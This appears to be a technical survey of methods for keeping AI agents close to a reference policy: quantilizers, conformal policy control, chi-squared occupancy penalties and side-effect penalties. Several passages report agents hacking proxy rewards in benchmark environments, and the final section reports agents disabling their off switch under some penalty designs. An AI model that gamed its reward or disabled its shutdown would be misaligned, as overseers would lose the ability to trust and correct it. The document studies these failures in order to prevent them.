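| Reference's expected cost | q = 1 (copy the reference) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.05 (always D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.78 | 4.56 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
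| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3 | −30 |

The best q rises with the reference's cost, and in the last row the engineers do best by copying the reference. To choose q, they therefore need at least a rough estimate of that cost, which they may never have measured.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how much the guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose some actions have hidden benefits of up to 0.1. An average cost of 0.02 could then come from a benefit of 0.1 in 90% of decisions and an average cost of 1.1 in the other 10%. If these costly actions have the highest expected reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from them, and its expected cost is 1.1 instead of 0.2.

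If hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the reference gives any guarantee. If the hidden costs have a known limit but the benefits do not, either copying the reference or maximising the reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the reference itself may be dangerous. If it causes a disaster in one in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one in 100 decisions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one in every decision. To keep the risk with q = 0.1 below one in 1,000, engineers need a reference that causes fewer than one disaster in 10,000 decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 recorded decisions without a disaster.

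*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a reference made by training a language model on human writing and asking it what a good person would do. The model might describe the plan of someone who sincerely but wrongly believes they are good. The more heavily the engineers select for performance, the more likely they are to pick the plan of something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI the model is imitating. A commenter replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than other optimisers in cases where the reference is safe and a little selection is enough, and thought an unsafe reference was a bigger problem than the risk added by selection. This seems right, because the engineers choose the factor 1/q but may not know the risk it multiplies.

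The guarantee can also fail over many steps, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make a ten-step plan 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference. Even a cap of 1.05 per step lets a 100-step plan become about 130 times as likely. This matters most when the harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, selling some shares is ordinary, but doing so a thousand times in a row might crash the market.

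Quantilizing complete runs of the task, rather than individual actions, keeps the factor at 10 however long the task is, but the gain in reward is much smaller. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and the reward at each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the reference. Choosing from the best tenth of actions at every step raises the expected total reward by about 175, while choosing from the best tenth of complete runs raises it by about 18.

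If the unknown cost is a sum of penalties for individual states, the engineers can cap the occupancy measure instead. A policy that visits no state more than k times as often as the reference incurs at most k times the reference's total penalty, even in a long task. This covers the market crash only if the state includes how many shares the agent has already sold.

The cap also limits how useful the agent can be. Success is a non-negative quantity too, so if the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is therefore more dangerous than its reference to the extent that it is more powerful. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since finding an action in the best thousandth requires about 1,000 draws.

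A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested that the engineers might avoid this by training a second model on the selected actions. But the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the cap might not hold exactly. Taylor proposed making a quantilizer more useful by requiring low impact only in some chosen domain, but Jermyn could not see how this avoids the trade-off.

This objection matters more for some tasks than for others. In the four-action example, quantilizing nearly triples the expected reward because the reference already takes good actions fairly often.

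### Quantilizers in three games

The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey nevertheless built quantilizers for three games in which the proxy reward differed from the true reward. Carey took recordings of people playing each game, kept those with the highest proxy reward, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The Video Pinball recordings came from an existing dataset.

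In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, although the goal was to finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to stay up and move forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball trapped. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game.

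The quantilizers did less well against a network that imitated all of the recordings. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than this network, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. These results match the theory only weakly, because Video Pinball was the only game in which the hidden reward was never positive and the guarantee applied.

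Small samples may explain part of the result. A q of 0.01 leaves about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings but only about 4 of the 380 pinball recordings.

### Setting the cap from data

A quantilizer's user has to choose q without measuring the harm. If engineers can record the harm they care about as a loss, they can use data to choose the cap. Prinster and colleagues do this in Conformal Policy Control using conformal methods, which are statistical methods that use held-out data to give guarantees without a model of how the data arise.

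The engineers start with a reference policy whose expected loss is at most α, the highest risk they will accept. They record its actions and the loss from each action, which can range from 0 to B. They also train an optimised policy, using any method they like, and hold back some of the records for calibration. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Start with a very small cap β.
2. Wherever an action's probability under the optimised policy is more than β times its reference probability, lower it to that value.
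3. Divide the results by their total so that they add up to one.
4. Estimate the expected loss of this policy from the calibration records, using importance weights.
5. If the estimate is at most α, raise β and repeat steps 2 to 4. Otherwise, go back to the last β that passed.
6. Draw actions from the resulting policy by rejection sampling.

Suppose there are three actions, X, Y and Z. The reference takes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the optimised policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 2, the upper limits are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so only Z exceeds its limit. Clipping leaves 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, and dividing by this total gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

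Z is now four times as likely as under the reference, because clipping limits the ratio to β = 2 but dividing by 0.5 then doubles it. The likelihood-ratio argument therefore holds with k = 4 for this policy, and engineers who used k = 2 would calculate a bound half as large as it should be.

The next table shows the policy for several values of β. For the last column, suppose that Z violates a constraint half the time, with a loss of 1, and that X and Y never do.

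| β | Total after clipping | Probabilities of X, Y and Z | Largest ratio | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 5.7 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 7 | 0.35 |

The smallest β gives the reference policy and the largest gives the optimised one. If the engineers knew the expected losses and had set α = 0.2, they would choose β = 2.

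In practice the method has to estimate the losses, so it adds an allowance for the next action, treating it as if it had the largest possible weight and caused the largest possible loss. Suppose there are 100 calibration records in exactly the expected proportions, with five violations. At β = 2, each violation has a weight of 4, all the weights add up to 100, and the estimate is (5 × 4 + 4)/(100 + 4), or about 0.23. This is above 0.2, so the method rejects β = 2 and stops at about 1.58. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, it would reach about 1.95.

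The direction of the search matters because the expected loss does not always rise with β. An optimised policy may avoid some dangerous actions that an intermediate policy still takes. If the engineers chose the largest β with a low enough estimate, they would tend to pick a value whose loss they had underestimated by chance. Instead, they start from the reference and stop at the first failure, so they use a value of β only if every smaller value they tried has also passed.

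Rejection sampling lets the engineers use the clipped policy without calculating the total in step 3, which is useful for a language model because it has too many possible answers to add up. One way is to draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability β · π_ref(a)/π_opt(a), or always if this is above one. With β = 2, the program always accepts X and Y but accepts Z 2/7 of the time. It accepts half of all draws, and X, Y and Z make up 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of those accepted. If β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the reference and reject actions that the optimised policy rarely takes.

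### The guarantee and its approximations

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another, so it measures how sensitive the calibration is to individual records. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. To keep the expected loss at or below 0.2 with the same ε, the engineers would have to set α to about 0.158.

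In the example with 100 records, replacing a harmless X with another violation by Z would lower β from 1.58 to about 1.30. Most replacements have a much smaller effect because violations are rare. But ε is an average over datasets the engineers might have collected, so they cannot determine it from the one they have.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of learning, each from a different policy, computing an exact weight requires a sum over every possible ordering of the data, which takes far too long. The implementation instead treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The guarantee does not strictly cover the implementation, so the experiments have to show whether the approximation works.

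The guarantee covers the average declared loss, not the return. The likelihood-ratio argument still limits other harms, since the policy in the example can have at most four times the reference's expected harm of any kind. This limit can be loose, because the method keeps raising β as long as the declared loss stays within its bound.

### Choosing data and designing sequences

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning, in which a program selects the data it will learn from. They used three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and people's use of healthcare. The program tended to select records for which its predictions were uncertain. They added an artificial constraint that made unusual records likely to be off limits, so selecting uncertain records made violations more likely.

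With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the target while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint, perhaps because the program wasted fewer choices on forbidden records.

The researchers also used the method to design sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles the search for useful biological molecules. Each sequence had 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and many sequences were infeasible, like a protein that no cell could produce. They trained a small language model on improvements found by an earlier search and used it as the reference. They then updated the model over several rounds, using the scores of its own proposals.

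The method kept the share of infeasible sequences under control while the scores still improved. Without it, the share quickly rose above 80%. Loose limits, above 0.6, gave slightly better results than no limit, though they allow more than half of the proposals to be infeasible. The experiment shows that moderate control can improve results when a violation only wastes a test, but it doesn't show this for the strict limits a hospital would want.

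A third experiment tested the upward search without changing a policy. The program removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, and the researchers set limits on the share of false claims among those it kept. The search met every limit and kept at least as many true claims as the other methods.

### Limiting harm to individuals

An average loss can hide harm to particular people. In an example from Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average outcome improves, so a bound on expected return would allow the treatment. Jin and Egami instead limit the probability that the policy treats somebody who would have done better without treatment:

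P( Y(π(X)) < Y(0) ) ≤ α

Here X describes the person, Y(0) is that person's outcome without treatment, and Y(π(X)) is their outcome under the new policy. Outcomes are either good or bad. The reference policy treats nobody, and the method compares each person's outcomes under the two policies.

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. Suppose 70% of treated patients in a trial recover, compared with 50% of untreated ones. These results are consistent with the treatment helping 20% of patients and harming nobody, but also with it helping 50% and harming 30%.

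Jin and Egami therefore use observable stand-ins for harm. Treatment cannot have harmed a treated patient who recovered, and it could not have made the outcome worse for an untreated patient who did badly. For each new person, the method compares the person's score with the scores of selected people in the trial and calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would do harm. It assigns treatment only if the p-value is at most α. In a randomised trial, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model behind the scores is wrong. With observational data, it holds only approximately in large samples, and it requires a good model of either the outcomes or how people came to receive treatment.

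The limit applies to the whole population. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 people, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50. If the policy treats only 100 people, up to half of them could be worse off.

Both conformal methods limit only the harm the engineers record, but conformal policy learning lacks the extra protection of a likelihood cap. Its reference policy never treats anyone, so any policy that treats some people exceeds every finite cap k. The likelihood-ratio argument therefore gives no limit on costs outside the recorded outcome, such as a side effect the trial did not measure.

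## Staying near the reference when the reward is only a proxy

Engineers who cannot record the harm they care about may still know that their proxy reward has agreed fairly well with the true reward on the behaviour they have seen. They can then bound the shortfall in true return, provided the new policy visits roughly the same states as the reference.

A bound on the proxy return alone is not enough. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error, then

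true gain = proxy gain − change in average error

where each term compares the new policy with the reference. The statistical tests for logged data limit only the proxy gain, and training for a high proxy return tends to steer the agent towards states where the error is large.

### A proxy that is right where the reference goes

Suppose the door on the robot's shortcut is always open, and the reference policy picks one of three routes at random. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each trip as a single decision whose reward is the trip's return.

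| Route | Share of reference trips | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 85% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Shortcut past the vase | 5% | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Dead end | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Over these trips the two returns have a correlation of 0.86, mainly because both are zero in the dead end. An agent that maximises the proxy always takes the shortcut. Its average proxy return rises from 5.42 to 8.1, while its true return falls from 5.20 to 3.6.

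Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Under this definition, the proxy can be very wrong in states the reference policy rarely visits. Earlier definitions were stricter. One accepted only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and another limited the error in every state, which rules out many realistic cases. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives like a human. But in a simulated motorway junction, an agent trained on average speed parked its car on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the agent never reached their destinations.

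### Two lower bounds on the true gain

To compare the two rewards, subtract each one's average under the reference and divide by its standard deviation there. Let g be the new policy's average standardised proxy reward and G its average standardised true reward. Both are then gains over the reference, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is

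χ² = Σ μ_new(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

It is zero if the policies visit everything equally often, and infinite if the new policy visits anything that the reference never visits.

Write P for the standardised proxy reward and T for the standardised true reward. Under the reference, the quantity P − rT has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The new policy's average of P − rT is g − rG, so

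g − rG ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

Rearranging gives the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues:

G ≥ [ g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ] / r

Liu and colleagues found a tighter bound. One way to see it is to split the true reward into rP and √(1 − r²) · W, where W is a standardised reward uncorrelated with the proxy. The rP part gains exactly rg. The shift in visits that raised the proxy by g accounts for g² of the chi-squared divergence, so only χ² − g² is left to do damage through W:

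G ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the paper's derivation, an adversary picks the worst true reward that has the required correlation with the proxy. Some reward always attains this bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from r, g and χ² alone.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations. A gain of this size requires a divergence of at least 2.25.

| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
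|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 | −0.359 |
| 25 | −1.875 | −1.662 |

Both bounds guarantee an improvement at a divergence of 4 and allow a loss at 9. They reach zero at the same point, where χ² = g²/(1 − r²). The newer bound therefore never guarantees an improvement when the older one doesn't, but it gives a better estimate of how much the policy gains or loses.

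In the robot example, always taking the shortcut has a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 and a proxy gain of 1.43. The older bound allows a loss of up to 0.94 standard deviations and the newer one up to 0.885, which is exactly what the robot loses. Always taking the corridor has a divergence of 0.18. Both bounds guarantee a gain of about 0.05 for this policy, and the actual gain is 0.39.

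For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which another policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In these cases, the bound gives the engineers no reason to replace the reference.

### Why similar actions can lead to different states

The bounds use occupancy measures, whereas the usual penalty in language-model training compares action probabilities. In a long task, two policies can have similar action probabilities but visit very different states. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test problems is a simulated insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the reference, but the small reductions accumulate until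 the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states is large here because glucose rarely reaches those levels under the reference.

They also prove that a penalty on action probabilities can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever its formula or strength. In their counterexample, an agent starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one, where the proxy reward is higher. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reference policy moves to the bad state with a probability of 1% at each step. It then spends about 50 discounted steps in the good state, while a policy that moves with a probability of 2% spends about 34. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the figures are 500 and 333. The difference in action probabilities is a tenth as large, but the agent still loses a third of its discounted time in the good state.

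The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. It matters when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, since each action then affects the model's later inputs.

### Why chi-squared is stricter about rare states

Both divergences depend on the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference's. Averaged under the new policy, the logarithm of this ratio gives the KL divergence, and the ratio itself, minus one, gives the chi-squared divergence. When the ratio goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, its logarithm only doubles.

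Suppose a language model's reference policy produces a certain nonsensical reply once in a million attempts, and the new policy produces it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the reference policy produced the reply only once in a billion attempts, the KL divergence would rise only to about 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 100,000.

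A chi-squared limit is looser than a quantilizer's cap because it restricts the average ratio instead of the largest one. A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth of single actions has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so with r = 0.8 its proxy gain must exceed 1.8 standard deviations before the bounds guarantee any improvement.

### Training with an occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training method called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). The agent maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference times √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation therefore calls for a stronger penalty. Nobody can compute the occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so each round of training estimates their ratio:

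1. Run the current policy and the reference, and record the states and actions that each visits.
2. Train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets of records apart. If trained perfectly, its output is the logarithm of the ratio of the occupancy measures.
3. Use this output to estimate the chi-squared divergence.
4. Reduce the proxy reward wherever the current policy goes more often than the reference.
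5. Update the policy with PPO.

The researchers compared this penalty with three others in five environments. The environments were the junction, the insulin pump, a simulated pandemic whose proxy omitted the political damage from lockdowns, a small language model, and a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. In the gridworld, standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered to the robot. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

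| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
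| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every environment. For glucose, neither action penalty improved on the reference, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. A KL penalty that compared visited states did almost as well, so what the penalty compared mattered more there than which divergence it used. In the gridworld, however, chi-squared on states and actions did much better than KL. All four penalties worked well in traffic, but in the pandemic the best of them closed only about a tenth of the gap.

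The language-model result is weaker evidence because the "true" reward was a larger reward model, which the researchers found an agent could also exploit. Chi-squared improved on the reference by 0.57 and KL by 0.44, and the KL results varied more between runs.

Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which engineers do not have. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning.

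### Training against the worst possible true reward

Liu and colleagues' method, max-min policy optimisation, trains the agent to maximise their own lower bound directly. They also train the discriminator for longer. In their tests, ORPO's policies still visited some states that the reference never visited, partly because an undertrained discriminator did not detect them. The correlation does not limit how low the true reward can be in such states.

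Each policy was evaluated under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. The reference scores zero on this scale, and the figures leave out states and actions that it never visited.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO with longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
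| Language model | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |
| Gridworld | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

The max-min method had the best worst-case score in every environment except the gridworld, but that score was below zero in all five. Copying the reference would have scored zero, so training failed to find the best policy for its objective, and none of the resulting policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference. In the traffic environment, the policy had a proxy gain of 3.63 and the assumed correlation was 0.3, so a guarantee would require a chi-squared divergence below about 14.5, but the worst-case score implies a divergence of about 80,000.

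Under the true reward, the max-min policies beat the reference in all five environments. ORPO scored higher than the max-min policies in traffic, the gridworld and the language model, but in the pandemic it scored −12.84, below both the reference's −12.01 and the max-min policy's −11.01. This suggests that worst-case training gives up some reward in exchange for protection, although five environments are too few to be sure.

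Another variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, so the adversary can choose only the weights. Under this stronger assumption, the worst-case scores were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which had been missing from training, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on listing the right features, which is close to the original problem of specifying the reward.

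Results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r in four of the environments. Only 13 of the 36 settings produced a higher true reward than the reference, compared with 15 of 36 for ORPO with matching penalties. They suggest starting with a moderate r of about 0.3 or 0.4 when nothing better is known. Those values worked in traffic and the gridworld, but produced policies worse than the reference in the pandemic and glucose environments.

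### How KL penalties fail

KL is still the standard penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers learned rewards with heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward even though their KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

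The proof raises the probability of errors above a chosen threshold t to c/t. Each of these errors adds more than t to the reward, so together they add at least c to the expected reward. The table below uses c = 10. Under the reference, errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
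|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence stays near 10 when the tail is light. With a heavy tail it falls almost to zero, so a KL penalty barely discourages the agent from collecting the extra proxy reward, while the chi-squared divergence grows. If the proxy's variance is finite, chi-squared always limits the proxy gain g, because g can never exceed √χ².

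If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy of this kind performs about as well as the reference. But when true losses are heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can have an enormous expected loss, because it makes rare disasters slightly more likely.

If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Without independence, a proxy with light-tailed errors can fail even if it is right on average. Suppose the proxy is noisy for replies of average quality and exact for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high proxy reward then picks out average replies with large positive errors, and the gain in true reward falls to zero.

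The researchers tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using its best result 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the reward hacking that others have observed in language models. Dependence between the error and the true reward is a more likely cause.

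A KL penalty can also fail because of the reference. The penalty usually keeps a language model close to a model that imitates people, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator does not mean staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted driver never runs a red light, but an imitator with limited data gives this a probability of 1%. The imitator is very accurate by the usual measure of imitation error. A new policy that matches the imitator also runs 1% of red lights, and its KL divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the driver. Chi-squared divergence would not help here, since it is also zero between the new policy and the imitator.

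The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every program that could have produced the human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward regardless of the consequences. If the addition takes Δ bits of code, the second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, and data from before the event cannot change this ratio. An agent that behaves like the second program therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits over its entire future. If Δ were 100 and the agent took a million more actions, the average would be at most about 0.0001 bits per action.

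More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and it proves that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. To test whether the argument matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model. The agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, with bad but not catastrophic results. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, so that it need not assign probability to things the humans would never do. That imitator is also intractable to compute exactly, and they had no practical version to test.

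The penalty can also be too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies references that imitate an expert and become overconfident about continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joystick. If both policies' actions have variance v, moving the average action 0.1 away from the reference's gives a KL divergence of 0.1²/(2v), which is 0.5 at v = 0.01 and 5 at v = 0.001. In the experiments, the reference's average action was good enough to reach 60% of the best possible performance, but shrinking the reference's variance made training unstable and lowered returns. The same imitator can have both problems, since it may be too vague in other states to rule out dangerous actions.

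### Estimating the correlation

The correlation bounds need a reference policy that visits states where someone has checked the proxy. Three of Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policies were imitations of a driving model, an insulin controller and a set of pandemic strategies. The bound compares the new policy with the imitation, so the check must cover what the imitation does, including its mistakes.

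The engineers also need a value for r, although they cannot see the true reward during training. If they learned the proxy from examples of the true reward, its prediction error gives a lower bound on r. For example, r is at least 0.8 when the mean squared error on the reference's states is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. If the proxy was not learned this way, Liu and colleagues suggest having experts score a sample of the reference's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation.

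The guaranteed gain depends considerably on the sample size. An estimate of 0.8 from 100 independent scores has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guaranteed gain in the earlier example with a divergence of 4 from 0.406 to about 0.15. With 1,000 scores, it would be about 0.33. The standard interval assumes independent, roughly normal data, but successive states in the same trip are not independent.

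Rare failures are harder to account for. In the three-route example, a sample of 20 trips has a 36% chance of containing no shortcut. The proxy and true returns then agree on every trip, and as long as the sample includes a dead end, the estimated correlation is exactly 1. The penalty disappears, so the agent takes the shortcut every time.

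## Building a penalty on side effects

Unlike the correlation bounds, an impact penalty doesn't depend on a sample of trips that happens to include the shortcut. It changes the agent's reward at each step to

r(s, a) − λ · d(s_next; s_base)

Here s_next is the state after the action, and s_base is the baseline state, which in this section is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the two states as a number, and λ is the penalty per unit of deviation.

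Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to explain why they penalize side effects instead of banning them. A rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty, the robot would still break eggs, because the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it wouldn't walk through the vase to save a few seconds.

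### Three deviation measures on a six-cell grid

Suppose the robot moves on this grid:

| A (depot) | B (vase) | C (office) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The robot starts in A. The shortcut through B takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through D, E and F takes four and leaves it intact. A state consists of the robot's cell and whether the vase is intact. There are 11 states, because the robot can't stand in B with the vase intact. Whether the robot first moves right to B or down to D, the baseline state is the robot in A with the vase intact.

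The simplest measure, unreachability, is based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of moves the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. Then

d = 1 − R(s_next; s_base)

The robot can return from D in one move, so with γ = 0.99 the deviation is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Moving right breaks the vase, and the robot can never return to a state where the vase is intact, so the deviation for that move is 1.

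Unreachability gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to push a box out of its way. The agent could not fully undo either available push, but one left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Unreachability penalised both equally, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

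Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state x, and takes the average:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s_base; x) − R(s_next; x), 0 )

Breaking the vase puts five of the 11 states out of reach, which gives a deviation of about 0.45. Moving down only makes some states one move further away, which gives about 0.006. Two vases that could break separately would have four combinations of broken and intact. Breaking one vase would put half of these out of reach, and breaking both would put three quarters out of reach. The measure therefore distinguishes small accidents from large ones, but it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical in large environments.

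Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions unrelated to the task. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue these goals if it tried. With V_i(s) as the best return for goal i from state s, and n goals, the measure is

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ | V_i(s_base) − V_i(s_next) |

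The table applies it to three goals, each of which pays 1 on completion, discounted by 0.99 per move.

| Auxiliary goal | Baseline state | After moving right | After moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach C | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Reach E with the vase intact | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reach D | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Average change | | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Almost all of the penalty for moving right comes from the second goal, which the robot can no longer achieve.

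### One formula, and whether to penalise gains

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the last two measures share a single form:

d = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s_base) − Vₓ(s_next) )

For relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is the reachability of state x, each weight is 1/|S|, and f keeps losses but sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, x runs over auxiliary goals, each weight is 1/n, and f takes the absolute value, so gains count as much as losses. Engineers can use either version of f with either measure.

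The choice of f makes almost no difference to the penalty for breaking the vase on the grid, but it matters a great deal for an agent with an off switch. If somebody is about to turn the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch then increases the agent's ability, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a small environment, comparing the agent's state with what would have happened had it never acted. Under both measures, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and did not when the penalty used absolute changes.

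A penalty that counts gains can still fail to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever then has a value of 250 and being off has a value of 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250. But if the agent has one more step before the shutdown, it can do nothing now and still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing with a single step of inaction therefore gives a penalty of only 1. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the agent with this one-step comparison disabled the switch, while an agent whose penalty simulated several steps of inaction did not.

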